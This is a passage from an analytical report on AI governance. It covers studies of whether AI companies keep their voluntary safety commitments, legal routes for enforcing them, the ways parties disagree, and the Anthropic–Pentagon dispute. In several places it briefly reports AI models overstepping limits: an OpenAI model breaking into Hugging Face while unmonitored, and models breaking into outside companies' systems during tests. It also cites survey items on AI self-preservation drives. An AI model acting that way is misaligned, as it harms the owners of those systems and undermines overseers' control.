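The same trade-off arises when companies publish model weights. AI Lab Watch wants companies to keep the weights of dangerous models private. In July 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia signed a letter in favour of open weights, and OpenAI signed later. According to Simon Willison, Anthropic did not sign and responded by warning of cyberattacks and biological attacks, but denied ever advocating a ban on open weights. Microsoft's proposal for customer checks would be hard to apply to a model that anyone can download. Microsoft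 and OpenAI could consistently support both open weights and strict controls if they kept their most dangerous models closed, but they would then have to say which models are too dangerous to publish.

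## Whether companies keep the commitments they make

Researchers have closely checked companies' compliance with two of the accepted lists, the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. Companies have had years to act on both. The White House accord of 2026 is too recent to judge because its first deadlines fall on 31 December.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that had accepted the eight commitments, including Apple, which had joined the first fifteen in July 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 items, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three items: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have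 access.

For each item, a company received one point if its own public documents were enough to show that it had done what the item describes, and zero otherwise. The researchers did not use leaks, press reports or outside analyses, and they counted only evidence available by the end of 2024.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. The average is 53.3% in the published paper's results, 54% in its abstract and 53% in Wang and colleagues' longer version.

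| Item | Companies with the point (of 16) | What earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 | A public account of capabilities |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 | Membership of a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute |
| Share information with government | 2 | An agreement giving the institute access to models |
| Test for all the risks named in the text | 2 | Red teaming that covered every area |
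| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 | Evidence of a team with resources or authority |
| Detect insider threats | 1 | A programme mentioned in the company's security standard |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 | No company's documents were sufficient |

Companies did best on commitments that were easy to keep or good for business. For example, describing what a model can do helps to sell it, and a company can join a consortium without telling the other members anything important.

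The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero. The paper's results section gives 22.9%, which is too high. The sixteen companies could earn one point on each of three items, for a total of 48. Only five earned any points, and none earned all three, so the total was at most 10, or 21%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each. If the other two companies earned one each, the total is 8, or 17%.

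### Scoring one item

In the 2023 text, companies commit "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". To score this commitment, Wang and colleagues had to define "empowering". They required a company to name such a team and to show in its documents that it gives the team adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection met these requirements.

Suppose Company B names a trust and safety team of forty people who advise managers before each release. Because the team can only advise and has no authority, the company passes only if forty people are "adequate", which depends on how many products they review. Company B would have passed if the scorers had required only a named team, and failed if they had required a team that can stop a release. All three criteria are reasonable ways to specify "empower", but the companies had not agreed to any of them.

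Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every item, and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. They call this substantial agreement, though two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time. The whole team then settled the other 117 scores by discussion. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to ambiguous wording in the commitments and to differences in how much detail the companies publish.

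They also had to decide how to score mixed evidence. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Another scorer could have decided that the encryption outweighed the partnerships and given no point.

Promises that did not apply to a company raised its score. Four items concern ways to identify AI-generated sound and images. Eight of the companies made no models that produce either but still received all four points, as many as Apple earned in total. If a company scored 11 out of 30, or 37%, and four of those points were for promises that did not apply to it, leaving out those items would reduce its score to 7 out of 26, or 27%.

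### What the scores cannot show

A company that kept a promise without publishing evidence of it received no point. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a zero on any of the others may mean only that the company published no evidence. OpenAI, for instance, got no point for detecting insider threats. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered an alleged spy in October 2026, whom the FBI has since arrested. OpenAI may therefore have had a programme that it never described, although it could also have set one up after 2024 or learned of the spy by chance.

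Companies may plausibly have said little about how they protect model weights because a detailed account could help a thief. Even so, at least one company satisfied each of the three items without revealing much. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the low scores on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, where eight companies scored zero, because people must know about a reward for it to attract reports. These scores are better evidence that companies did not keep their promise.

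High scores can overstate a company's conduct, because a company can publish a good policy and not follow it. OpenAI had the best score for 2024, but in July 2026 one of its models broke into Hugging Face while the company was not monitoring the model. The incident does not refute the study, which covered different questions and an earlier period, but it does show that a high score gives little assurance about later conduct.

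The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to keep it and whether they would have done it anyway.

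### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. Its latest *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities). They used public documents, press reports, test results and a survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

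No company scored above C+. The table shows the overall and safety framework grades, along with the institute's findings on two sets of voluntary commitments. The evidence runs to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Framework promised in Seoul | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Published | Signed |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Published | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Published | Signed |
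| Meta | D+ | C− | Published | Declined |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D− | D− | Not published | No public position |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | Made no promise | No public position |
| xAI | F | D | Published | Signed the safety and security chapter |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Made no promise | No public position |
| Mistral | F | F | Not published | Signed |

These grades measure how safe the experts think a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its commitments. Alibaba made no promise in Seoul and has a better overall grade than xAI, which made one and published its framework. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely, but a company that never promised to support such a ban breaks no commitment by not endorsing the call.

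The index does contain some evidence of broken or withdrawn promises. The institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. It also compared companies' policies on employees who report wrongdoing with how the companies had treated employees who spoke out. The experts judged that four companies' treatment of these employees did not match their policies. The gap was widest at Meta, which had enforced an agreement barring a former employee from criticising it. Such comparisons come closer to measuring conduct than counting published documents does, but they depend on cases that became public.

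Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a C came from general agreement or from averaging a B and a D. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

### Trackers of the Seoul commitments

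The companies that accepted the Seoul commitments had until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. Four more companies had joined the original sixteen by 2025. At the end of 2025, METR's public list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed twelve companies with a framework and six without: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

The remaining two are harder to classify. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR puts them in a separate category, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had failed to honour the commitment. The number of companies that broke it is six or eight, depending on what counts as a safety framework.

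The companies did worse on a stricter test. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, checked the original sixteen against each part of the promise and found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed at least one.

The content of the frameworks is harder to assess. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied its peers' best practice on every criterion, so companies could raise their scores substantially without new science.

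Many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that this vagueness makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments. So for most of the Seoul promise, a tracker can show that a company published a document but not that the company followed it.

### How a voluntary commitment gains legal force

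A law can penalize a company for breaking a commitment it made voluntarily. The table compares three ways of doing this as of December 2026.

| Legal route | What it can enforce | Position in December 2026 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A company's own published framework | In force; the state is still working out parts of it | The company writes most of the framework |
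| EU code of practice | The AI Act's duties, which the code explains how to meet | Duties apply; the European Commission can impose fines | Companies may refuse to sign |
| Consumer law | Statements that mislead customers | States are suing OpenAI over harm to minors | Vague promises are hard to prove false |

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only their own staff use. If a company fails to follow its framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages these risks. It thus turns a commitment that companies first made voluntarily into a legal duty.

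A court would still have to decide what counts as a violation, which Stelling and colleagues describe as legally unclear. If a framework says that the company "may consider" a pause, the company can hardly violate it by not pausing. The fine is also small for a large developer. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes, so most of the deterrence would have to come from damage to its reputation or from fines for many violations. In November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argued in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the act would affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

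Some duties in SB 53 apply regardless of what a company has promised. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Under SB 53, it must still report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a general limit of 72 hours.

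But the definition of such an incident is narrow. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model's break-in to another company's computers that hurt no one might count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

**The EU code of practice** sets out one way for providers of general-purpose models to fulfil the duties the AI Act has placed on them since August 2025. Signing is voluntary and the code is not binding, but a company that follows it can use that to show regulators that it is obeying the Act. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, is still subject to the Act and must show compliance in some other way.

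The code is more specific than most of the voluntary lists. A signatory whose models pose systemic risks must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. It must also report serious incidents to the office within 2 to 15 days, depending on their severity, send updates every four weeks, and deliver a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The public may not see these documents. Mistral, which has signed the code but published no framework, could therefore satisfy the code and still break its Seoul promise.

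Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining these providers in August 2026, by up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, which is much harder to ignore than California's $1 million. The Commission has had this power for only four months, so it is too early to judge how it will use it.

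Consumer law can apply to promises that no AI law covers. In the United States, federal and state authorities can act against a company whose public statements mislead customers about something that matters to them. They have long used this power to enforce privacy policies, which companies often publish voluntarily. In 2011, the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. It obtained an order against the company, and in 2019 imposed a $5 billion penalty for violating that order.

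A promise about AI safety could receive the same treatment if it is specific and customers rely on it. A prosecutor could disprove "We test every model for help with self-harm before release," but "We take safety seriously" is too vague to disprove. It would also be hard to show that customers chose a chatbot because its developer had promised to guard the model weights.

In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Hashim and Irwin report that the attorneys general modelled the suit on a consumer-protection case that New Mexico brought against Meta. The suit shows that states will use consumer law against frontier developers, but it concerns harm to children and does not test whether a court would enforce the Seoul or White House commitments.

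### Whether voluntary commitments work without penalties

Critics of voluntary commitments argue that companies will tend to keep the promises that don't hurt their business and drop the rest. In their view, a company gets good publicity on the day it signs, but if keeping a promise later means delaying a product, its rivals gain customers.

The evidence fits this prediction fairly well. All sixteen companies in the White House study described what their models can do, but only two shared information with the government in the way the scorers required. Four leading developers have weakened their pledges to pause, and keeping those pledges could have cost them more than keeping almost any other. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have created a lasting alternative.

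But some companies did more than the argument predicts. Anthropic met 24 of the 30 items in the White House study without any threat of a fine, and twelve companies wrote frameworks after Seoul. These companies may have acted out of conviction, to please customers and staff, or because they expected laws to follow. The scores don't show which of these motives mattered. If the companies did expect laws, the prospect of penalties was already having an effect.

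Defenders see voluntary commitments as preparation for law. The companies that made commitments in 2023 said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. After the Seoul summit, companies learned to write safety frameworks, which SB 53 and the EU code then required. Voluntary practice also gives legislators evidence of what is feasible. If one company already has an executive in charge of risk, as Anthropic does, its rivals cannot easily argue that a rule requiring one is unworkable.

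This defence has more support in Brussels and Sacramento than in Washington. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of these commitments, so companies' promises influenced the details of European regulation more than the decision to regulate. The US federal government obtained voluntary commitments in 2023 and again in 2026, and Duball reports that it is sticking with self-regulation. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the 2026 accord as a path towards a self-regulatory standard. So some supporters of a voluntary commitment may expect it to lead to a law, while others expect it to make one unnecessary.

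Turning a company's own promises into law also gives its lawyers a reason to remove anything specific from its framework, because the company can be fined for breaking it. OpenAI and Anthropic now have separate documents for legal compliance, which could leave their more ambitious promises outside what regulators enforce. The EU code reduces this incentive by specifying what a framework must contain, so a signatory cannot avoid liability simply by promising less. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must address but lets the company decide how much to promise on each.

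## Disagreement about values, facts, interests and meanings

A company may refuse a specific commitment because of a difference over values, facts, interests or the meaning of the words. The remedy depends on the cause. Better evidence can help resolve a disagreement about a model's risks, but it won't resolve a conflict between two companies competing for the same customers.

### Four kinds of disagreement

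Suppose a government proposes that outside auditors examine every frontier model before release. The table lists four objections a developer might have and a test for each kind of disagreement.

| Disagreement about | The developer's objection | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Auditors would miss the dangerous flaws | Would the dispute end if both sides accepted the same facts? |
| Interests | The delay would cost the developer sales, which a rival would gain | Would it end if both sides had the same incentives? |
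| Meanings | The developer takes "examine" to mean that it must hand over its model weights | Would it end if both sides agreed on a definition? |
| Values | Companies should be free to sell a product unless someone shows that it is harmful | Would it continue despite shared facts, equal incentives and agreed definitions? |

Nobody can give two companies identical incentives, so these tests are mostly thought experiments, but researchers can approximate them. They can show both sides the same evidence and see whether anyone changes position, compare people who have money at stake with people who don't, or ask both sides to argue without using the disputed word. Any disagreement these methods leave unexplained counts as disagreement about values, so a researcher who overlooks a commercial motive will tend to mistake a dispute about money for one about values.

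Facts and values are also hard to separate when the evidence is uncertain. Two people may agree that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous but disagree about releasing it, because only one thinks the benefits justify that risk. If they argue about whether the model is "safe", they will seem to disagree about a fact.

### Essentially contested concepts

Some disputes over a word continue however carefully people define it. The philosopher Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that this can happen without anyone being confused or insincere. He called a concept essentially contested if its proper use inevitably involves endless disputes about how to use it properly.

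His main example is an imaginary sport, something like skittles, with no points, no judges and no end of season. The champions are the team that plays best. One team specialises in fast bowling, another in accuracy, and others in swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call their team the true champions and try to win over undecided spectators. The fast team's supporters accept that accuracy matters, but think speed matters more.

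Gallie sets out seven conditions:

1. The concept expresses approval of some achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances, in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others use the concept differently, has some appreciation of their criteria, and defends its own use against theirs.
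6. All sides trace their use back to an example whose authority they accept, such as an admired team of the past.
7. It is plausible that the continuing competition between them keeps up or improves the achievement.

The first four conditions are necessary, and the fifth completes the definition. Gallie added the last two to answer the objection that the teams might be playing different games under one name. A confused term covers two concepts, and the argument should stop once people tell them apart.

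Mittelstadt describes fairness and dignity as essentially contested, and the description suits fairness well. In the dispute over the COMPAS software, both sides could define their measures exactly but still disagreed about which one made a risk score fair. Gallie's sixth condition is harder to meet because no single model of fairness is admired by everyone. But Gallie applies the condition loosely. For democracy, he accepts a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality as the model.

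Transparency looks more like a confused term, at least in part. One person may want published source code, while another wants to know why a bank refused a loan. Once they notice that they are asking for different things, neither has to prove the other wrong about what the word means, and a company could satisfy both.

Gallie found two popular uses of "social justice". In one, justice means that people receive what they have earned. In the other, it means that people cooperate and share what they produce so that everyone who takes part can live a worthwhile life. The Dumfries House Principles call for a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. On the first view, a developer that took large risks may deserve most of the profit. On the second, the workers who labelled its training data should be paid enough to live decently, whatever the market rate.

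An agreed definition would not end this dispute. If the drafters defined "fair" in the first way, supporters of the second would either object to the definition or accept it and argue that AI's benefits should be distributed on a basis other than fairness. The dispute therefore passes the test for a disagreement about values, even though it seems to be about a word.

### Whether to publish model weights

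The long-running dispute over whether developers should publish model weights contains all four kinds of disagreement, in different proportions.

Little of the disagreement is about what words mean. Some people call a model "open" if anyone can download its weights, and others only if the developer also publishes the training data and code. If everyone agreed to discuss only the weights, they would argue less about the label, but developers would still disagree about whether to release the weights.

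Interests account for more of the disagreement. Ee and O'Brien mention business incentives on both sides. A company that sells access to a model through its own servers could lose customers if anyone could run a free copy. A company that sells chips, such as Nvidia, may gain if thousands of firms run models themselves. If a government compensated developers for every sale they lost by publishing their models, some would probably change their position, but the dispute would continue because people with no models to sell take both sides.

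Researchers can investigate the factual questions of whether outsiders will find safety problems that the developer missed and whether publishing a model will help malicious users. For example, they can count the flaws that outsiders report, or measure how much more amateurs achieve with the model than with a search engine. For many models, the answers might settle whether to publish. If tests showed convincingly that a model gave attackers no useful help, most of the security objections to publishing it would disappear.

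People would still disagree about values when a model is both very useful and dangerous, even if they agreed on its effects. Suppose everyone agreed that publishing a model would save 100 lives a year by making medical research cheaper, but would also lead to attacks that killed an average of 10 people a year. One person would publish it because 90 more people would live. Another would refuse because a company should not hand out the means to kill, even if more people benefit than die. A third might publish it mainly so that poorer countries would not have to depend on a few American companies.

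Developers could still agree on a lot before reaching this point. For example, they could all promise to test whether a model would help users with weapons before publishing its weights.

### The argument that values block agreement

The usual explanation for the lack of a common list of commitments can be set out as follows:

1. To make a commitment concrete, its drafters must settle the meaning of contested concepts such as fairness.
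2. People settle these concepts according to their values.
3. The parties' values differ.
4. No accepted method ranks those values.
5. The parties will therefore not agree on a common list of concrete commitments.

Mittelstadt comes close to this argument, but he doesn't claim that a common list is impossible. He argues that people interpret contested concepts through their political and philosophical beliefs, and predicts that conflicting practical requirements will "almost certainly" emerge as people apply the principles in different sectors.

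The conclusion is too strong. The six companies that signed the White House accord have since accepted five commitments with dates, most of them concrete. A defender of the argument could reply that this list is short and omits the most divisive subjects. The argument also assumes that parties with different values cannot accept the same commitment for different reasons. If they can, the conclusion does not follow even if all four premises are true.

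### Commitments without contested concepts

The first premise is true of some commitments. Under the Hiroshima code of 2023, organisations should not deploy AI in ways that undermine democratic values. Gallie lists three views of what democracy mainly is: the power of the majority to choose and remove governments, an equal chance for every citizen to reach political office, or citizens' continuous participation in politics. Suppose a government used a chatbot to consult every citizen each week and postponed an election because it already knew what people wanted. This might be democratic on the third view but would not be on the first. Anyone checking whether the chatbot's developer had followed the code would have to choose between these views.

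Process commitments often avoid this problem. A company can promise to hire an outside auditor by a certain date, or to report serious incidents within 15 days, without deciding what fairness or democracy is.

Disagreements about contested concepts may recur when the auditor starts work. An auditor who has to decide whether software is unfairly biased must choose a measure of fairness. The auditor could instead publish the results for several measures and let readers judge. This would give the public useful information, but it wouldn't settle whether the company may sell the software.

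Some pass marks are much less divisive. Hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should give strangers working instructions for making nerve gas, so a developer can promise to prevent this without first settling a moral dispute. The first premise therefore applies mainly to commitments that require a judgement on a divisive question, such as whether a product is fair enough to sell. It applies much less to commitments to investigate, disclose or prevent something that all sides condemn.

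### Commercial and national rivalry

The second premise leaves out interests. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development regardless of what its rivals did, it cited those rivals and did not argue that catastrophes had become more acceptable. If that was its real reason, giving all developers the same incentives would remove much of its objection to pausing.

Carroll and colleagues attribute the wider failure to apply ethical principles to commercial pressure. Companies have replaced universities as the leaders of AI research, and they compete for customers and answer to shareholders. Ethical features cost money, are technically difficult and require compromises with other goals. Mittelstadt adds that without an equivalent of medicine's duty to the patient, ethical decisions in AI development become competitive instead of cooperative.

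The distinction between interests and values matters in practice, even though putting shareholders first is partly a value itself. A rule that binds every competitor equally can remove the fear of losing customers to a less careful rival, but it cannot satisfy someone who thinks the rule is wrong.

National rivalry is harder to classify. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a halt to AI development partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A government that objects to what authoritarian rulers would do with AI would still object if it governed the rival country, whereas one that simply wants to be the most powerful would then want that country to lead. Officials can have both motives, and outsiders can't reliably separate them.

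### OpenAI's use of "ethics" and "safety"

The words a company uses might indicate its values. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* examined what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. The researchers counted words with software and then read the documents that mentioned ethics.

Of 424 articles on OpenAI's website, 16 (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word such as "ethical". In 2024, the articles mentioned "ethics" 7 times, "risk" 386 times, and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. Most of the 16 articles used an ethics word only once. The article with the most uses announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title, at Uber, included "ethics". OpenAI had labelled 52 of its research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of those used "ethics" in the text.

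The researchers conclude that OpenAI has absorbed ethics into safety, at the expense of concerns about society and justice, and they call this ethics washing. On that reading, the company's values or interests have narrowed what it talks about. But the difference could also be one of meaning, since OpenAI may discuss protecting children as a safety issue, while a philosopher would call it an ethical question.

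The study shows how word counts can mislead. The word "policy" appeared 143 times on the website in 2017, but mostly as a technical term for the rule by which a program chooses its actions, and rarely in the sense of government or company policy. The researchers noticed this by examining the phrases in which the word occurred. They also found that when OpenAI mentioned bias or discrimination, it usually treated them as technical or reputational matters. This is better evidence of a narrower outlook than the low count for "ethics".

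OpenAI's use of ethics words also varied with its audience. They appeared in 31 of 180 research publications (17.2%), more than four times the rate on the website. Two of the three publications that used them most, including the 2020 report on verifiable claims, had co-authors from outside the company. The variation suggests that OpenAI's vocabulary depended on more than its values, although outside co-authors may have chosen some of the words. The study therefore gives the argument about values only weak support, and it covers only one company.

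### How much users' values differ

Carroll and colleagues provide more direct evidence for the third premise. They asked 829 participants to each imagine being a patient, a loan applicant or a student, and to make 11 choices between pairs of AI systems. Each system came with four of the eleven principles from the 2019 count of AI guidelines. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each principle added to a system's appeal.

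Privacy added the most, followed by fairness and transparency. Sustainability and solidarity added the least. The effects were modest. If two systems differ only in that one offers privacy and the other solidarity, the estimates imply that about 56% of people would choose the one with privacy. The figure is about 60% for Australians and 52% for Chinese participants.

Chinese participants also gave less weight to avoiding harm than the whole sample did, and Australians gave it more. Germans did not differ significantly from the whole sample on any principle, and Americans differed only in giving more weight to trust. Participants' priorities also varied with the system's use. Fairness was the most popular principle for loans, while avoiding harm gained importance in medicine.

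These results show that people's preferences differ, but not that their values are the cause. A Chinese participant might care about privacy as much as an Australian does but doubt that any company would protect it. The experiment did not hold participants' beliefs about companies or the law constant. The Chinese participants also came from a different recruitment website and were on average almost ten years younger than the American ones.

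The researchers also sorted participants into four groups by their choices alone:

| Group | Share of participants | What mattered to them |
|---|---|---|
| "Ethically disengaged" | 47% | Only responsibility, and not strongly |
| "Balanced moderates" | 32% | Every principle except solidarity, with fairness and transparency first |
| "Privacy-centric" | 13% | Privacy far above the rest |
| "Safety conscious" | 8% | Avoiding harm far above the rest |

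Carroll and colleagues suggest that people in the largest group trust institutions to oversee AI and see no need to think about each principle. The experiment did not test this, and some participants may instead have found the choices hard. If the suggestion is correct, almost half the sample would accept many different lists of principles, as long as someone was responsible for applying them.

The design also made participants choose between principles. Choosing a private system over a fair one does not mean opposing fairness, and a developer can often provide both. Different rankings prevent agreement only when a developer has to give up one thing to get another. Users also do not negotiate the lists. In the 2023 expert survey, whose respondents were closer to the negotiations, a majority supported each of 49 practices out of 50, although abstract wording probably raised support. So the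 third premise is true, but people with different values still agree about many commitments.

### Why AI experts disagree about catastrophic risk

Disagreement about facts may explain a large part of the dispute over the most serious risks. Well-known researchers have put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe threatening humanity's existence at anything from almost zero to 99%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out why. ("P(doom)" is slang for that probability.)

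Field emailed 1,090 people who worked on or studied machine learning, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements that Field had drawn from interviews by another researcher, Vael Gates. In those interviews, Gates presented AI experts with the standard arguments about catastrophic risk and asked for their views. The table shows four of the statements. The last three columns give average ratings on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

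| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

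The answers formed two clusters, with some experts regarding AI as a tool that people can control and others as an agent that they might not be able to control. The second and third statements are predictions about how AI will behave. The fourth is about what researchers ought to do, and it had the most support. The shares of experts who agreed with the first and the fourth add up to 120%, so at least a fifth agreed with both. They thought others exaggerated the danger but still wanted researchers to be concerned about it.

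Another statement was that some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that people should care about. This is closer to a question of values, and 57% agreed. Field found little connection between the answers and the experts' other views. This also suggests the dispute about catastrophe is more about what AI will do than about what matters morally, though one question cannot cover all of a person's values.

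Field thinks many sceptics don't know the arguments well enough to have rejected them. Only 21% of the experts knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Those who knew more about it were less likely to consider the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

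Field gave each participant one of four short texts to see whether arguments would change their minds. One was by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and another was a magazine article that did not mention catastrophic risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. Field takes this as a sign that people hold coherent worldviews that resist change.

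The experiment is a poor substitute for giving both sides the same facts. Participants spent less than five minutes reading, and only 87 continued past that stage, about 22 for each text. With groups that small, Field could have detected only a large effect. A better test would have sceptics and worried experts examine the same evidence together for weeks, and then record which disagreements remained.

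People's hopes may also affect their predictions. Experts who wanted someone to soon build AI that surpasses the best human scientists gave the statement about turning AIs off an average rating of 3.4, while those who wanted no one ever to build it gave 1.8. Some experts may instead have wanted to go ahead because they already considered AI controllable.

Most people Field contacted did not reply, and most of the few safety researchers who took part came from the fellowship programme that supported the study. The results are also old for this field. Field published them in February 2025, when 42% of the experts thought AI that surpasses humans was too far away to worry about. In 2026, AI models broke into outside companies' systems during tests, which gave experts much better evidence about how hard such models are to control. Disagreements about facts can shrink as evidence like this accumulates.

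### The view that only institutions are missing

The fourth premise is probably true, since no ranking of values has won general acceptance. But people can choose a rule without first ranking their values. Parliaments and courts routinely do this by following procedures that the losing side also regards as fair. Frontier developers, however, work in several countries and have no common parliament or court.

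Pope Leo XIV regards this lack of institutions as perhaps the most urgent problem. He addressed AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026 (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026), by a cognitive scientist who attended the speech and endorsed it, quotes him as saying that "we already know many of the ethical principles" that should guide AI. He said the world needs institutions, especially international ones, that can put these principles into practice. He called for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine decisions about AI, challenge them and obtain remedies for harm.

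Several of the industry's failures support the Pope's view. Nobody argued that OpenAI's model had been right to break into Hugging Face. Few people think companies should ignore insider threats, yet only one of the sixteen companies in the White House study had published evidence of a programme to detect them. In both cases the principle was clear, and an independent body with access to the companies could have checked whether they were acting on it.

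Medicine also supports this view. Mittelstadt notes that doctors disagree a great deal about what "health" means, yet medical institutions developed detailed standards without first agreeing on a definition.

But the Pope said only that "many" of the principles are already known. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) leaves out "many". Some of the principles in his speech are still disputed. He said that the world should share the benefits of AI equitably, especially with those most in need, which is closer to Gallie's second account of social justice than to the first. He also said that machines are tools, not persons, and that giving them rights could obscure human responsibility. Someone who thinks future AI systems might have welfare could agree with him about legal personhood and still want limits on how developers treat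 those systems. An institution would have to take a position on such questions or leave them to each country.

The founders of an international body would also have to agree on its powers. Some human rights campaigners oppose a single global regulator, and the White House has so far let companies police themselves. A government could accept every principle in the Pope's speech and still refuse to join because it expected the body to be ineffective or feared that a rival would ignore the rules.

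## The dispute over military and surveillance uses

A government and a company can fail to agree on a commitment even when both disclaim any wish to do what it forbids. In February 2026 Anthropic insisted on two limits on the US military's use of its AI model Claude: no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. DW quotes a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the military had "no interest" in such surveillance and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. But the Pentagon rejected the limits and declared Anthropic a risk to national security. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War.)

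### How the dispute unfolded

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon came to allow some things its ordinary terms did not, such as offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited the two disputed uses. Officials did not treat this as a danger at first. They gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Relations then broke down:

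- **Autumn 2025:** The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.
- **9 January 2026:** Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.
- **24 February:** Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's concerns were "understandable" but that the Pentagon had other suppliers, which would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.
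- **26 February:** Amodei publicly refused.
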